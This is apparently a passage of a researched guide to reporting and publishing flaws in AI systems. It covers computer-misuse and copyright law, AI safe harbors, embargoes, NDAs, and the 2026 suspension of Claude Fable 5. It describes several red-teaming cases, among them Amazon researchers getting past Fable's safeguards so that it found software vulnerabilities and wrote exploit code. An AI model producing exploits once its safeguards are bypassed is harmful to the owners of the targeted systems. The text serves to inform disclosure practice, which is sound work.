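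In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, when the results are used mainly to make products or their users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify. The department also told prosecutors not to charge anyone merely for breaking a website's terms of service.

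The policy makes a federal case against a careful finder unlikely, but it gives her no defense in court if a prosecutor charges her anyway. State prosecutors and private companies don't have to follow the policy, and the department can withdraw it.

The policy is also limited to security research, which leaves out much of what people test AI for. In comments to the White House science office, HackerOne (2025) warned that the policy does not explicitly cover good-faith tests for other kinds of harm. It has asked the department to add such tests. HackerOne earns money from outside testing, but its reading matches the policy's wording.

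The gap matters less to most lay finders than to researchers. Someone who uses her own account to compare a chatbot's answers in two dialects hasn't exceeded the access she was given. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban, or collects 50,000 answers with a script that the terms prohibit, may need the policy's protection and can't be sure of having it.

### Copyright law and AI testing

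Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The ban can apply even to someone who copies nothing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office, and one of these covers good-faith security research.

Until 2021, that exemption applied only to research that complied with all other laws, so a researcher who broke an unrelated law could also lose the exemption. Rapid7 (2021), a security company that had proposed new wording, reports that the office removed this condition with the Justice Department's support. The other laws still apply, but breaking one no longer automatically removes the exemption.

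Researchers then asked for a similar exemption for testing whether generative AI produces biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, supported it. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* explains that she thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. The Library of Congress (2024) adopted its final rule that October without the exemption. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Copyright Office official Suzy Wilson stressed that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself.

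The decision helped testers in one respect, because the office also confirmed that common ways of testing AI do not by themselves violate section 1201, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out. Perlmutter's reasoning is persuasive as far as it goes, since an exemption from copyright law would not restore a researcher's account if a company closed it for asking forbidden questions.

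The U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October that it would recommend renewing every existing Section 1201 exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemption for security research should therefore continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

The office has also grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, mentions captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. He doesn't mention AI testing, but his list is incomplete, so another class may cover it. He quotes the office as confirming that an existing exemption lets some academic researchers break digital locks to compile training data, which is different from testing a chatbot. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit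 evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

### Britain and Belgium

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to try to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence for the basic offense is two years in prison. The act contains no defense for good-faith research, so a finder who knowingly exceeds her authorization must rely on prosecutors deciding that charging her is not in the public interest.

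Campaigners have wanted such a defense for years. In June 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, reported that a proposed version would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers. In July, it reported advocates' complaints that the proposal excluded people who look for bug bounties. By September, it was reporting a "live" reform clause, but the clause would protect nobody until it became law. A defense as narrow as the one described in June would not protect a pupil.

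British finders therefore depend heavily on permission. If an organization has agreed to the testing in advance, the access is authorized and the finder does not need the defense that British law lacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supports such agreements. In July 2026, it joined American, Dutch and Japanese agencies in publishing advice on running a disclosure program, including wording for a safe harbor, according to *Policy Pulse*.

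Belgium protects finders even when the organization has promised nothing. It introduced this protection in February 2023 and carried it over into its 2024 law implementing the NIS 2 Directive. A person who looks for a vulnerability and reports it does not commit certain computer offenses if she:

- has no intention to defraud or cause harm
- sends a short notice to the organization and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of the discovery
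- sends a full report within 72 hours
- does only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the vulnerability
- does not publish it without the Centre's agreement

Anyone can qualify, even without training. But the deadlines are short for someone who has never heard of them, and a pupil who spends the weekend wondering whom to tell might lose her protection. The law also can't prevent prosecution in another country, which could matter if the company or its servers are abroad.

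In July 2026, Latvia's defense ministry opened a consultation on a similar law, which would let researchers probe the systems of essential services and some other organizations. *Policy Pulse* observes that the draft bases protection on outcomes rather than intentions, and would let researchers access only the data they need to find the vulnerability. This would help young finders, because it is easier to show how many records someone opened than why.

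### The 2024 proposal for AI safe harbors

Laws on computer access don't stop a company from closing an account. In January 2024, the film artist Reid Southen described how Midjourney had banned him after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. He opened more accounts to continue, and Midjourney banned those too.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two kinds of protection. Under a *legal safe harbor*, AI developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that followed their disclosure policies. Under a *technical safe harbor*, they would also protect researchers from losing their accounts for such research.

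The technical part is harder to provide because a researcher testing a safeguard and a criminal trying to defeat it may type the same words. The proposal suggests that companies let independent organizations, such as universities, decide which researchers should get protected access. Companies would also need a fair way for people to appeal suspensions.

Vetting in advance works well for an academic with a planned study, but it doesn't help the student with the cold, who didn't know she would find a flaw. The appeal would help her more, provided the person who reads it can see both her report and the conversation that triggered the ban.

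A 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and 32 others, which also proposed the standard flaw report, repeated the call for safe harbors. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the paper also recommends that governments buying AI systems favor those open to outside evaluation. The same approach could work for schools, because a company with no interest in protecting researchers may still want to sell to them.

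### HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor

HackerOne published standard terms for AI testing on 20 January 2026. As SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) explains, an organization that adopts them makes four commitments:

- to treat good-faith AI research as authorized
- to refrain from legal action against it
- to exempt it, within limits, from restrictive terms of service
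- to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized research

The terms are meant to cover AI safety and unexpected behavior as well as security, which partly fills the gap in the Justice Department's policy. HackerOne's customers can choose whether to adopt them. Most schools and pharmacies are probably not customers, but any organization can write a similar promise itself.

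Companies that adopt the terms can display a banner on their HackerOne pages. Neither CyberScoop nor SiliconANGLE named an adopter when the terms came out, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. A company can have a HackerOne program without adopting the terms, so a finder should check its page for the banner before relying on them.

The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has a similar limit in its own safe harbor for security research. It treats research that follows its rules as authorized under the CFAA, the DMCA and state computer-crime laws, and promises not to sue or call the police over accidental violations. But it says it can't authorize research on anyone else's systems or protect a researcher from another company.

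GitHub also keeps the sole right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith. This weakens the promise, because the company judging the finder may be embarrassed by the finding. GitHub's advice to ask before doing anything doubtful is therefore worth following with any company, since written permission is much better evidence of authorization than a finder's own reading of the rules.

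### Four hard cases

Suppose a chatbot shows a user part of a stranger's medical record when she asks about something else, as seemed to happen to Uzonyi. She used her own account normally and did not try to obtain the record, so she has not intentionally exceeded her access, which is the test in US law, or knowingly done so, which is the test in British law. What she does next matters more, because if she asks the chatbot for the rest of the record, she can no longer say that the leak was an accident, and if she posts it, she may violate the stranger's privacy.

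Changing a number in a web address is riskier. If the address of a pupil's saved conversation ends in 1041, she might wonder whether 1042 would show her someone else's. Testing this requires no password and takes two seconds.

American courts have not clearly decided whether collecting data by changing ID numbers in web addresses is a crime under the CFAA. Andrew Auernheimer was convicted under the act in 2012 after he and another man collected about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T's website, using a program that worked through the ID numbers in the site's web addresses. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. It did not rule on whether the access was a crime, although it remarked that nobody had shown that the program got past a password or similar barrier. *Van Buren* probably makes a conviction on such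 facts harder to obtain, but the remaining legal risk is not one a pupil should take.

In 2005 a British court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, for altering a web address to try to reach part of a site that he wasn't meant to see. The site collected donations for tsunami victims, and he had become suspicious that it was fake after giving money. He took nothing, and the judge expressed regret about convicting him, but Cuthbert had to pay a £400 fine and £600 in costs.

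In Belgium, opening one neighboring record might count as necessary to confirm the vulnerability if she reported it in time, but opening fifty would not. The safest course anywhere is to leave the number alone and write, "The address of my conversation ends in 1041. Could you check whether changing it shows other people's conversations?" The company can lawfully test this in a minute.

A friend's permission to use her account may not be enough, because the company owns the computers and its terms may forbid sharing passwords. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that users' consent no longer protected another company once Facebook had told it to stop accessing the site.

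A more recent dispute, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns customers who give an AI agent their Amazon passwords against Amazon's wishes. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar whose analysis Policy Pulse summarized in July 2026, describes the law as unsettled but argues that someone acting on an account holder's behalf should be treated like the account holder. On his view, a girl who logs in because her friend asked her to check something has a better case than one who borrows the account to run her own experiments. If the friend doesn't know about the experiments, the borrower has no permission from anyone. It is much simpler for the friend to type the question herself, because then only one person has to explain it if the company objects.

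The school tutor combines several of these problems. Suppose the company that runs it has adopted HackerOne's terms and says on the tutor's page that good-faith AI research is welcome, but the developer of the underlying model has not adopted the terms. A pupil wants to test whether the tutor gives dangerous answers.

The tutor company can authorize the pupil to use its website, exempt her from its terms and promise not to sue. But her questions also go to the developer's model, and the developer has made no such commitments. It might treat her questions as misuse and suspend the tutor company's access, and every school that uses the tutor would then lose it. A lawsuit against the pupil seems far less likely. If the developer did sue, the tutor company's promise of support would help, although such a promise need not include paying for a lawyer. GitHub, for instance, promises only to make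 it known that the researcher followed its rules.

The pupil can report anything she notices in normal schoolwork without worrying about this. Before any deliberate testing, an adult should ask the tutor company whether its contract with the developer permits the test, and get the answer in writing. It would be better if the contract covered this from the start, because the companies can negotiate with each other and the pupil can't. Whether either company's terms bind a minor depends on her age and where she lives.

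### Why sexual material involving children is different

In all these cases, the owner's permission can make an act lawful, but it can't do so for sexual images of children, because the law forbids making, having or sharing the material itself. An AI company can't authorize a finder to possess such images, and testing the filter might not be a defense.

In the United States, federal law on child sexual abuse material covers photographs and computer-generated images that look like a real child. A person charged with possession has a narrow defense if she had fewer than three images, showed them to nobody except the police, and promptly destroyed or reported them. The defense does not cover sending them to anyone else, so a finder who attaches an image to a bug report could make her legal position much worse while trying to help.

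The law in England and Wales also covers AI images that look like photographs. Courts have treated knowingly opening or downloading such an image as "making" it. Someone charged with possession can argue that she had a legitimate reason, or that she was sent the image without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A court decides whether a reason is legitimate, so an amateur tester shouldn't count on that defence.

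European Union law requires member states to criminalize possessing child sexual abuse material and knowingly accessing it online, and Belgium criminalizes both. Belgium's protection for people who report vulnerabilities covers a list of computer and secrecy offenses that does not include possessing or accessing this material.

These laws also make it hard for professionals to check whether a model could produce such images. In November 2025, the British government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill, which would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-safety organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under strict conditions. The government argued that developers could otherwise act only after someone had made the images and put them online. The foundation had counted 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material, up from 199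 a year earlier. The exception is only for organizations the government has chosen, so it would not cover a student or independent researcher who decided to help.

A finder should never ask a model for this material, even to confirm someone else's report, because the request may be a crime even if the model refuses. If the material appears unexpectedly, she should close it without copying it and tell a responsible adult. The police or her country's specialist hotline, such as Child Focus in Belgium, can explain what to do about anything still on the device.

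## When a finding may be published

Some countries restrict when a finder may publish a flaw, even if she found it legally. Belgium legally protects her only if she doesn't publish without the Centre for Cybersecurity's agreement. Since September 2021, China has forbidden researchers to publish details of a vulnerability before a fix is available, or to share them with foreign organizations other than the vendor, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Elsewhere, a finder usually has to wait only if she has agreed to, for example by accepting the terms of a bounty program. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* calls an embargo without such an agreement a courtesy to the vendor.

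### The argument for an embargo

The courtesy makes sense if four things are true:

- publishing the flaw before a fix would help someone exploit it
- the recipient can fix it
- the recipient will fix it before attackers find it themselves
- users can't protect themselves in the meantime

Keeping a flaw secret protects nobody if publishing it wouldn't help attackers. If no fix is coming, waiting only delays the warning. Users who could avoid the danger by changing a setting need to know about it now.

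How long a flaw stays secret depends partly on how likely other people are to find it. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a preprint about AI and software vulnerabilities, cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held *zero-days* each year. (A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the vendor has had no time to prepare a fix.) At a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo would be about 1.4%:

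1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 0.014

AI tools may have made that estimate too low. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed to a five-day embargo on a Linux vulnerability called Dirty Frag, but others who had independently found the same class of vulnerability published it within hours. Tarreau's *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one member of a security mailing list was tempted to give up embargoes for anything found with a language model, and another agreed that such findings should count as already public. Dahlman (2026) pointed out in the same discussion that the lists involved allow embargoes of at most 14 days.

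Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but that the time from report to fix and from disclosure to attack has so far not changed noticeably. These figures are for ordinary software, and AI flaws may be easier or harder to rediscover. Others could probably easily find a jailbreak that a hobbyist found by chatting, whereas a flaw that only speakers of one dialect would notice could stay hidden for years.

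### Testing the argument on four flaws

Suppose a parent opens her son's saved chats on a homework site and sees a classmate's instead. This *data leak* is a good reason for an embargo, because publication would encourage other people to look for private chats, and the company can repair the fault or switch off saved chats. Pupils can stop typing private things into the site, but they may not be able to remove what is already there.

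The argument for waiting weakens when many companies have the same leak and only some of them fix it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how someone watching encrypted internet traffic can use the size and timing of data packets to guess what a person is discussing with a chatbot. The researchers began notifying AI providers (28, by their count) in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By then, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defenses in place, but other providers had declined to act, and several had not answered repeated messages. The embargo gave the four companies time to protect their users, but it only delayed a warning to the other companies' customers, who might have kept sensitive questions off shared networks had they known. Publishing in November was right, because further waiting would have helped very few people.

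Publishing a *universal jailbreak* is much more dangerous. Project Zero (2019), Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, argues that publishing an unfixed software bug seldom helps attackers much, because turning it into an attack usually takes a lot more skilled work. A jailbreak may need no further work, since anyone can paste in a prompt. The people it endangers can do nothing to protect themselves. Companies can often block a jailbreak, but a finder can't easily tell whether a slightly different version still works. She should therefore keep the prompt private even if the company misses every deadline, though saying that the jailbreak exists is much less risky.

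The argument for delaying publication is very weak for most *biased output*, because the harm needs no attacker. The developer may take months to retrain the model, but a school that learns its chatbot treats one dialect worse can stop using it to mark essays the same day. The finder might still give the company a few days to check her results, which is fair and could save her from publishing a mistake. A longer embargo makes sense if someone could exploit the bias, for example because a moderation filter misses threats written in that dialect.

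Finally, a company may say that the system is working as intended. The title of the paper by Piao and colleagues quotes one such answer, that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". If a company has reviewed a report and refuses to act, CERT/CC considers the reporter's obligation to the company over. In these cases, Google Project Zero publishes the technical details and its own assessment of the vendor's response. This gives companies a reason to review reports carefully, because they can't reject a vulnerability and still expect the finder to keep it secret.

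The custom that a finder may publish a flaw once the company declines the report needs an exception for AI. A software company that declines a report has usually looked at the bug and judged it harmless. An AI company may reject a jailbreak because its program excludes all jailbreaks, without considering what this one can do. The finder is then free to say that the company declined her report, but that doesn't make the prompt any safer to publish.

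### The argument for publication

Companies work faster when they know a report will become public. For over a decade before Google Project Zero adopted deadlines, its researchers let vendors choose the timing. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. From the introduction of the 90-day deadline to July 2025, vendors fixed the flaws in 95.5% of the project's 2,131 closed reports in time. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

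Part of this success may come from Google's reputation. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports before those without a deadline, so other finders may have waited longer. A parent who gives a homework company 45 days can't expect the same attention.

Researchers have also studied whether publication speeds up repairs. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) set out to measure how both attackers and vendors respond. The 2010 study by Arora and others that FLARE-AI's makers cite found a large effect on vendors. A 2020 analysis of 473 exploited vulnerabilities by the security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute seems to contradict it. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and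 did not make companies feel any urgency.

Both results could be right. A public description of a flaw may be enough to hurry a vendor, and publishing a working attack as well would then mainly help criminals. The Kenna analysis also covers only exploited vulnerabilities, so it leaves out any that a vendor fixed quickly after publication and nobody exploited.

These studies may not apply well to AI. They depend on knowing when a patch came out, and a model may have no such date if its developer only makes a bad answer rarer. Public pressure could also lead a company to block the exact prompt in the news and leave similar ones working. Software fixes can be incomplete too (Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully), but a programmer can inspect the corrected code. The companies in these studies were also mostly dealing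 with attackers, whereas publicity about a biased answer can embarrass a company without giving anyone a means of attack.

Publication has other benefits that don't depend on the company's response. Users learn what to avoid: if the pharmacy's customers knew that the chatbot gives wrong answers about painkillers, they could check the leaflets in their medicine boxes. Other people can also test the claim and correct it, as Twitter users did when they tried their own photos in the cropping tool. A finder who asked only 20 questions may have seen an unusual number of errors by chance, and she would probably want to know.

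Finders also deserve credit, particularly beginners who have no other public work, but credit can usually wait until the flaw is fixed. CERT/CC promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to name the reporter when it publishes, unless the reporter asks it not to.

### Deadlines

CERT/CC normally publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists. It thinks this deadline is already difficult for a large organization, and that if nobody published unfixed vulnerabilities responsibly, frustrated finders would publish them on their own to force vendors to act. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of VulnCheck, a company that researches vulnerabilities, allows 120 days.

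| Organization | Usual deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Probably sooner | Negotiable, especially if the fix requires changing a standard |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Up to 14 days if a fix is nearly ready |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

Project Zero gives users 30 days to install a fix before it publishes the details of a flaw. If a vendor releases a fix on day 40, for example, Project Zero publishes on day 70. If there is no fix by day 90, it publishes that day, though it may wait if the vendor commits to a fix by day 104. Even then, it publishes by day 120 at the latest. It has made ten exceptions in more than 2,100 cases. The longest, 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in computer processors.

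These deadlines differ, which suggests that none of them is scientifically correct. For a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, the extra 30 days are often unnecessary because users don't have to install a fix. Forty-five days seems a reasonable starting point for an exploitable flaw in such a product, with more time if the company explains why it needs an extension.

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has also been testing *Reporting Transparency*. About a week after reporting a vulnerability, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) explained that the maker of a component often has a fix that the companies building the component into phones or other products haven't yet passed on. Those companies learn from the early notice to expect a fix. Willis accepted that the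 notice might bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no such customers. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had mixed feelings about the change (Schneier on Security, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025).

The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six vulnerabilities from 2026 that were past their deadline. Five were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and the team deserves credit for publishing its employer's delays. The trial was also meant to show how long fixes take to reach users' devices, but the page lists the date they arrived as "Unknown" for most of the fixed vulnerabilities. The page therefore can't yet show whether early notices get fixes to users sooner.

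Early notices could work well for AI because so many schools and companies use the same few models. A pharmacy that learned of an open report about its chatbot's model could ask the developer whether customers were at risk. Attackers would learn very little from the notice, since they already assume that models have flaws. They would learn more if it named the dangerous subject, so the notice can leave that out at first.

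### How much detail to publish

A finder can publish some facts and keep others private. The parent who saw a classmate's chats could choose among five levels of detail, each including the ones above it.

| Level | What she could publish | What readers could do before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | She has reported a privacy flaw in a homework site | Very little |
| Affected system | The name of the site | Schools can ask the company about it |
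| Effect | The site sometimes shows one pupil another pupil's chats | Pupils can stop typing private things into it |
| General method | The type of fault that causes this | Other companies can check their own sites, and attackers know what to try |
| Working prompt or steps | Exactly what to type or click | Anyone can repeat it, including engineers and attackers |

Until the flaw is fixed, the finder should normally describe only its effect, not the method. Knowing the effect is enough for pupils to protect themselves, and the company already has the remaining details. If the fault is very simple, even the effect may reveal the method, so she should ask someone with technical knowledge to read her text before she publishes it.

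How much detail to publish depends on the flaw. For the cold remedies, the exact question is the most useful thing to publish, because customers need to know which answer is wrong and nobody can use the question to attack them. Publishing the exact prompt for a universal jailbreak would greatly help attackers without helping ordinary readers. Researchers who need it to check the claim can get it privately.

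Security organizations have long disagreed about publishing working attacks. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule in October 2000, it said it would continue to withhold them, Government Technology reported at the time. Project Zero releases demonstration code, normally after a fix, so that defenders can test the repair and recognize attacks. It also argues that attackers soon work out the vulnerability anyway by studying the patch. This second argument is weaker for a hosted chatbot, because outsiders can't download the company's new filter and study it.

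Researchers can also publish a paper during an embargo. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes weaknesses in systems that let AI agents buy things. The researchers notified three organizations on 6 July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo, then published their findings without the exploits or exact code locations. They withheld these details even though Google had declined their reports, and planned to release everything on 4 October.

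Withholding details is not enough by itself, because users remain just as exposed if the finder tells nobody who can fix the problem. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their code or prompts. The other half withheld them, but the reviewers found no other concrete measure in those papers to reduce the risk, such as reporting a flaw to the company or giving defenders specific advice.

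### The dispute over NDAs

An NDA can turn an embargo into a permanent ban on publication. OpenAI and Anthropic require NDAs in their private programs for biological jailbreaks. There is a good case for secrecy in this field, because a detailed answer about a biological weapon remains dangerous after the company has blocked the prompt that produced it, and the same prompt may still work on another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who criticize these contracts, agree that NDAs address a serious risk, because an attacker could use a jailbreak that a researcher publishes before the company fixes it.

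Critics object to confidentiality contracts that last forever and cover everything. Such contracts prevent the public from learning how often safeguards fail or how long companies take to repair them. They also don't clearly allow a finder to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness. By the older custom in software security, researchers kept quiet for a few months but could privately tell other affected parties during that time.

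Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why finders should accept a contract of silence in return for "the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without payment. Her objection is hard to answer when a finder has already found a flaw and only wants to report it. It is less convincing when a company supplies secret test questions and special access, because the finder gets something in return for staying silent and can turn the offer down.

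Strict terms can also backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X, a social network, because the alternative is to keep them secret indefinitely. They also mention comments on the website Hacker News criticizing one of OpenAI's biology programs, including one from a user who was interested in the work but thought the NDA was too much to ask. Online comments can't show how many skilled people stay away, but a program that loses even a few may miss serious jailbreaks.

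Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose limiting NDAs in content and time. The NDA would cover harmful answers and full prompts. Once the company had fixed the jailbreak, or an agreed period had passed, the researcher could describe the work in general terms. She could also inform governments, and other developers whose models were affected. Both test AI models and would benefit from being able to discuss their findings, but the proposal is sensible because it protects the dangerous material without hiding that a safeguard failed. The contract would need to define "general terms" clearly, or the company could still object to almost any description.

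Before joining a program, finders should decide whether they want to publish. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* advise anyone who plans to publish their findings to avoid private programs, which require secrecy by default. VulnCheck refuses to take part in any program that forbids publication.

### What to do when nobody replies

Suppose the parent reports the leak to the homework company and gets no reply. She has signed no NDA, and the company has no disclosure policy. The following timeline is one reasonable way to proceed, based on established customs and judgments about this case.

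| Day | What the parent does | Established custom | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports the leak to the company and the school, and says she plans to publish on day 49 | Giving a date | Choosing day 49 |
| 14 | Sends a reminder, to a second address if possible | Trying repeatedly to make contact | Waiting two weeks |
| 21 | Asks CERT/CC for help | Turning to a coordinator | Doing so after three weeks |
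| 42 | Sends the company the text she plans to publish | Giving a few days' notice | Allowing a full week |
| 49 | Publishes the site's name, the effect and advice for pupils | Publishing after a long silence | Leaving out the method |

The six-week wait comes from a CERT/CC rule for vendors that have replied at least once. CERT/CC considers such a vendor unresponsive after at least two weeks of unanswered messages, provided that the agreed embargo has expired or, if there was none, that six weeks have passed since the vendor's last reply. CERT/CC says a reporter who can't reach a vendor at all may publish or look for a coordinator, and it sets no waiting time. The parent is therefore waiting longer than CERT/CC requires, which is sensible while pupils' chats are at risk and the school can warn them privately.

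CERT/CC may decline the case. If it accepts, it initially plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to reach the company, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If it first tried on day 21, publication would come around day 66, and the parent should normally use that date instead of her own.

The notice on day 42 should be short and not sound like a threat. She could write, "I plan to publish the attached text next Tuesday. Please tell me if anything in it is wrong or if you need more time to fix the problem." She should not mention money, because CERT/CC has seen inexperienced companies react badly even to a question about a bounty. The published text must not include the classmate's name or chats.

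If the company replies on day 45 with a believable plan, she can extend the embargo, but she doesn't have to wait indefinitely. If she learns that someone is already using the leak to read pupils' chats, the embargo has lost its purpose, and she should help the school warn pupils at once.

In public HackerOne programs that require mutual agreement to disclose, a finder may publish as a last resort if 180 days have passed without the company answering her formal disclosure request and she has followed up at least every 30 days. Even then, the program's own policy may forbid it.

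The parent's final step would reveal less for a universal jailbreak. About ten months after Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to SpaceXAI, he and Gleave published the company's name and the kind of danger, but not the prompt. Ten months is not a customary waiting period, but withholding the prompt was plainly sensible.

The student with the cold doesn't need to wait seven weeks, because an attacker couldn't use her finding. She can report the answer to the pharmacy and post a warning the same day, with the date, her exact question and the fact that two of the three answers were wrong.

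## Disputes over whether a finding is real and serious

If the student posts her warning about the cold remedies, the pharmacy may reply that it asked the same question and got the right answer. She can respond with her screenshots and her count. It is harder to respond if the pharmacy admits the mistake but says no customer would ever take both remedies, because they are then arguing about how much the flaw matters. In June 2026, one of the most capable AI models was taken off the market for almost three weeks because of an argument of this kind.

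### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos. Fable had much stronger safeguards so that the public could use it.

By Friday, people had reported some possible jailbreaks to Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company dismissed them as harmless answers or minor findings that gave nobody Mythos's special abilities.

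Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. On Thursday night Amazon called officials in the Trump administration, and at least five other companies had called by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Jeremy Kahn of Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to the White House himself.

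Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, later wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

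At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls. These barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter against Amazon's technique. Fable returned on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic accepted the new filter but still described the finding as minor.

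### Whether weaker models could do the same

Both sides agreed that Amazon's technique worked but disagreed about how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic tested other models to find out. Less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code to exploit one of those vulnerabilities.

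If that is right, an attacker gained almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable for these tasks. But Anthropic, which Fortune (2026) valued at roughly $1 trillion, chose the tests, ran them and reported the results while the government was keeping the company's best models off the market. Anthropic's announcement names the models but doesn't say how many attempts each one needed, so readers can't tell whether Haiku succeeded on its first try or only after many. Still, Amazon could repeat the tests, so a false claim would be risky.

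Giving weaker models the same tasks also can't show whether Amazon's results were modest because the technique never produces anything worse or because the researchers stopped there. Finding out would require trying harder tasks on Fable itself. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe how it checked. The government seems to have worried that such abilities were exposed. Axios' sources said that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, and an official said other models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

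Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", because the researchers had asked for help that ordinary defenders need. According to Kahn, she also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the flaw and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was right about the effect on defenders, since the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests, but the filter also stops the technique almost every time.

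About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organized by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. The letter made the same comparison with other models. Moussouris signed it, so it isn't entirely separate from her review, and signatories didn't have to test Fable. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did test Fable's safeguards. They found both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's summary of their view.

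On the public evidence, Anthropic probably judged the finding correctly. The government's letter gave no technical details, and an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking mostly criticized Anthropic's "lack of seriousness". Outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they haven't seen, though officials may have known something they couldn't publish.

### Who should judge a finding

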